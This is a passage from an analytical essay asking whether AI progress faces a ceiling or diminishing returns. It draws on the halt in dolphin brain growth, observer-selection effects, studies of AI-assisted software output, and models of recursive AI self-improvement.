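The plateau raises the chance of a ceiling for dolphins to 26 per cent, but such a ceiling need not apply to machines. If there is a one in five chance that it would, the plateau makes a ceiling on AI only 0.2 percentage points more likely.

The plateau is much stronger evidence against the idea that a large brain always leads to a larger one. If that idea were right, a halt this long might have had a 5 per cent chance. Someone who started with even odds between that idea and the explanation that the drawbacks of larger brains halted growth would end up at 18 to 1 against the idea.

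Human evolution is better evidence about a ceiling on intelligence than the dolphin plateau is. Brains in the human lineage more than tripled in size, and unless dolphins match people in ways nobody has measured, whatever stopped dolphins was not a ceiling on all minds. It could still have been a ceiling on whale brains, perhaps because their neurons are so thinly spread. But a limit that comes from the structure of a whale's cortex gives little reason to expect one in a computer.

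### The observer problem

Armstrong points out in *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* that our own existence can't settle whether intelligence is hard to evolve, because only an intelligent species can ask the question. Great apes don't help much, because an intelligent species tends to have intelligent relatives. Armstrong therefore looks to dolphins, and then to octopuses, whose last common ancestor with us was probably less than a centimetre long and had a very simple brain at most. He infers that evolution can get from such an animal to a dolphin fairly easily, but he still counts the step from dolphin to human among those that might be very unlikely.

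In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom raise the observer problem as an objection to a more hopeful argument, which says that engineers should be able to build human-level AI because blind evolution produced human intelligence. The problem is that observers will find that intelligence arose on their own planet no matter how rarely it arises elsewhere.

Even octopuses may not be fully independent evidence. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three ways to read the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may evolve easily, there may be a hard step between these animals and us, or the brain of our shared ancestor may have happened to have an unusually extensible design. In the third case, dolphins and octopuses would have inherited that design just as humans did, and nobody would be around to study the animals on planets without that luck.

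There is also a bias in the other direction, because the first species to build technology will find that no other lineage on its planet has done so, even if some would have a few million years later.

There are perhaps only four reasonably separate lineages of clever animals besides humans: toothed whales, elephants, crows and octopuses. Humans are left out because they had to exist for anyone to do the counting. None of the four has developed advanced technology. If each had a 1 in 2 chance of doing so by now, all four would fail only 6 per cent of the time. If each had a 1 in 10 chance, all four would fail 66 per cent of the time, and with a 1 in 1,000 chance, nearly always. Four failures are fairly good evidence that technology doesn't usually follow from cleverness, but we can't tell from them whether that outcome is rare or extremely rare.

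Shulman told Patel that he doesn't think the observer problem matters much for AI. If the improbable event was the origin of cells or of brains, engineers can skip it, since they already exist and have chosen to build computers. This is a good answer for those early steps, but if the improbable step lies between dolphins and humans, engineers still have to find their own way to achieve it.

### Evolution and AI development compared

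The argument from dolphins also needs AI development to resemble evolution in the ways that matter for a halt. On most points it does not:

| | Animal lineage | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for more capacity | The animal, with its own food and time | Companies and their investors |
| What more capacity costs | Energy, and a longer childhood that fewer animals survive | Chips and electricity, nearly in proportion to the amount |
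| Whether each step must pay for itself | Yes, in surviving offspring | No, if investors expect a later return |
| Means of action | One body, which changes over many generations | Any computer, machine or person that the system can direct |
| Whether learning can be copied | Partly and slowly, by learners who start afresh | Exactly, to every suitable computer |

The third row removes much of the reason to expect a halt like the dolphins', because AI companies can spend money for years on systems that do not yet earn it back. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the companies' budgets are financed more by investors' expectations than by current revenue. But the systems must still pay off eventually, because investors can lose patience.

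Copying also makes a large difference. A dolphin that carries sponges can pass the habit to her daughters, one at a time over several years. Shulman points out that a better chip design improves only the chips made after it, whereas better AI software can run at once on all suitable existing chips.

Patel suggested in the interview that the pressures against intelligence in other animals do not act on neural networks. A network can spend a long time learning without the risk of being eaten by a predator, and its developers are deliberately training it to be more capable. Shulman agreed and further argued that animals are badly undertrained.

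He based this on the Chinchilla result, DeepMind's rule for matching training data to model size. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who published it in 2022, found that a model and its training data should grow together as computation increases. The usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. If each of the roughly 100 trillion connections in a human brain counts as a parameter, the brain should train on 2,000 trillion tokens. At ten tokens a second for 16 hours a day, this would take about 9.5 million years.

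The comparison is loose, because evolution has shaped a brain's structure before it starts learning, and Shulman says that animals learn more efficiently than today's models. Still, if he is roughly right, dolphins show how much a large brain achieves with a few years of experience, and developers can give models far more experience than that.

None of this shows that more computation will keep working. The cost of computation rises nearly in proportion to the amount used, but ability rises more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about 17 per cent more effective computation, which counts both the amount of computation and how efficiently the software uses it. Ten points take nearly five times as much, and a hundred points nearly five million times as much. Returns therefore diminish steeply for machines, much as they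 do in the toy model of brain growth, where ability has no ceiling.

### What survives of the argument

Despite these differences, we can still make the narrower claim that extra intelligence is worth less wherever data, experiments or means of action are scarce. This claim applies to machines as much as to dolphins, and it doesn't require intelligence to have an upper limit.

The idea has a well-known defender in the AI industry. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, borrows the economists' term "marginal returns", the extra output from one more unit of an input. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks people should ask in the same way how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. He lists five things that can hold intelligence back:

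- The outside world has its own speed, as Kelly had argued about experiments on cells, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing, as Kelly had argued about particle physics.
- Some systems are inherently unpredictable.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts.
- Physical laws limit the speed of signals and the energy efficiency of computers.

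Unpredictable systems show how returns can fall steeply without reaching zero. If errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days, and another thousandfold improvement adds another ten.

Amodei expects many of the other constraints to loosen over time. Suppose a medical project takes four years of thinking and six years of waiting for experiments. Instant thinking would shorten it from ten years to six. If AI also invented methods that halved the waiting, the project would take three. He thinks AI could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as frequent, partly because people could have made some past discoveries much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. The example is less convincing than it looks,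 because the useful oddity is easy to pick out in hindsight, and a cleverer biologist would have had many others to investigate. Amodei's company also sells AI, so he has a reason to expect high returns from intelligence.

A limit caps the total progress a system can make, while a delay only slows it. If each improvement makes possible another half as large, the total never exceeds twice the size of the first. If each makes possible another of the same size but takes a year instead of a month, progress is 12 times slower but has no upper bound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the two separately in its model of AI research, with one term for how much harder improvements become and another for the time before an improvement speeds up later research.

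### From more code to more software

Software development is a good test of the narrower claim because AI already writes code very well and researchers can measure what happens to the code afterwards. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

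| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, therefore rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work needed at each stage, such as reviewing code. In their model, with the parameters they estimated, the output of a stage is

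(0.75*x*^(−3) + 0.25*h*^(−3))^(−1/3),

where *x* is what arrives from the stage before and *h* is human effort. Both equal 1 before AI. If *h* stays at 1, doubling *x* raises the output by 43 per cent and multiplying it by ten raises it by 59 per cent. Beyond that, even unlimited code adds almost nothing.

This apparent ceiling rises as soon as AI takes over some of the human work. If *h* doubles along with *x*, so does the output. The newer tools already seem to be taking over some of that work. Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to the oldest tools and predicted what the newer ones would achieve if they helped only with writing code. The interactive agents raised the number of files, commits and submitted changes well above these predictions, presumably because they also help at those later stages. The study is therefore better evidence that AI's effect on software production is delayed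 than that it is limited.

What happened after release is harder to classify. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the three marketplaces with usage data, and the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 per cent. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. If people have no more time for apps, the payoff has reached a limit set by the surroundings, and better programming won't raise that limit. Demirer and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, and they have barely a year of data on the newer tools. Their results also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

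### Whether AI research feeds on itself

AI research matters most to the argument, because a system that improves its own successors might escape the diminishing returns that stop an animal's brain from growing. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

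- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows;
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They put the first at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at 6.5, using the Epoch index. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

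To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models that are 16 points apart, the earlier of which dates from February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. That works out to 9 per cent a point over the 16 points, and multiplying the three numbers gives about 0.56.

The estimate is very rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably too high. A survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent a point. At the bottom of that range, the effect would have to be about seven times stronger to reach the threshold, in line with Naam's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 times. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those would be worth 19 per cent, enough to pass the threshold.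 Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

If the product is below 1, algorithms in this model would keep improving without reaching a ceiling, even with fixed staff and chips, but by a smaller percentage each year. In practice these inputs are growing too, and the world's stock of AI chips more than triples each year.

Cunningham and colleagues do describe real ceilings on parts of the process. A routine that already runs at half its greatest possible efficiency can only double. Other methods have much more room, since the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has fallen by a factor of 700. They also consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough computation to use them:

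capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *T* is the computation for training. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. A lab short of chips would then gain as little from further ingenuity as a dolphin might from knowing how to use a tool it cannot hold. If the lab doubled its computation to 20, though, capability would jump to 400, because the better algorithms would already be waiting. Studies of past progress suggest that algorithms have in fact helped large models most, so a shortage of chips or electricity could hold research back for a long time.

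AI might also improve quickly at research tasks that are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, but slowly at work that depends on judgement or scarce data. The feedback loop could then accelerate sharply without much effect on the rest of the economy. This would be a payoff limit for the slower kinds of work, though discoveries in the faster kinds might later relax it.

### What would count as evidence of a limit

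Direct observations of AI are much better evidence about its limits than dolphins are. They stand as follows in late 2026:

| Observation | What it would support | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores level off on many unrelated tests that are still far from their maximum, despite more computation, better data and freedom to experiment | A ceiling | Not seen |
| Larger models are still more capable, but developers stop building them because the gain isn't worth the cost | A payoff limit | Not seen |
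| AI does more and more of a task, but useful results hardly increase | A payoff limit or a delay | Partly seen in software |
| Progress slows because of a shortage of chips, electricity or permission to build | Neither | Some local obstacles |
| Scores stop rising on a test that models have nearly completed | Neither | Common |

Scores on the Epoch index are still rising by about 14 points a year, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from below 1 per cent to over 60 per cent in six months. This is strong evidence that AI had not reached a ceiling on these abilities when the year began, but it can't rule out a higher one.

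A limit on AI's benefits is harder to rule out, because it could differ between kinds of work. In programming, the next figures to watch are software releases and use. If both catch up with coding activity as AI takes over reviewing and testing, they were only lagging behind it. If AI does nearly all of that work and use still doesn't rise, people probably didn't want much more software.

Obstacles to construction are easy to mistake for either kind of limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If such cancellations slowed AI, the cause would be political, and progress could resume wherever companies got permission to build.

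Outsiders would have trouble recognising a ceiling early, because they have only uncertain estimates of how much computation has gone into models since 2024. If scores rose more slowly, outsiders could not tell whether more computation had stopped helping or companies had stopped adding it. Companies could help by publishing how much computation they used to train each model.
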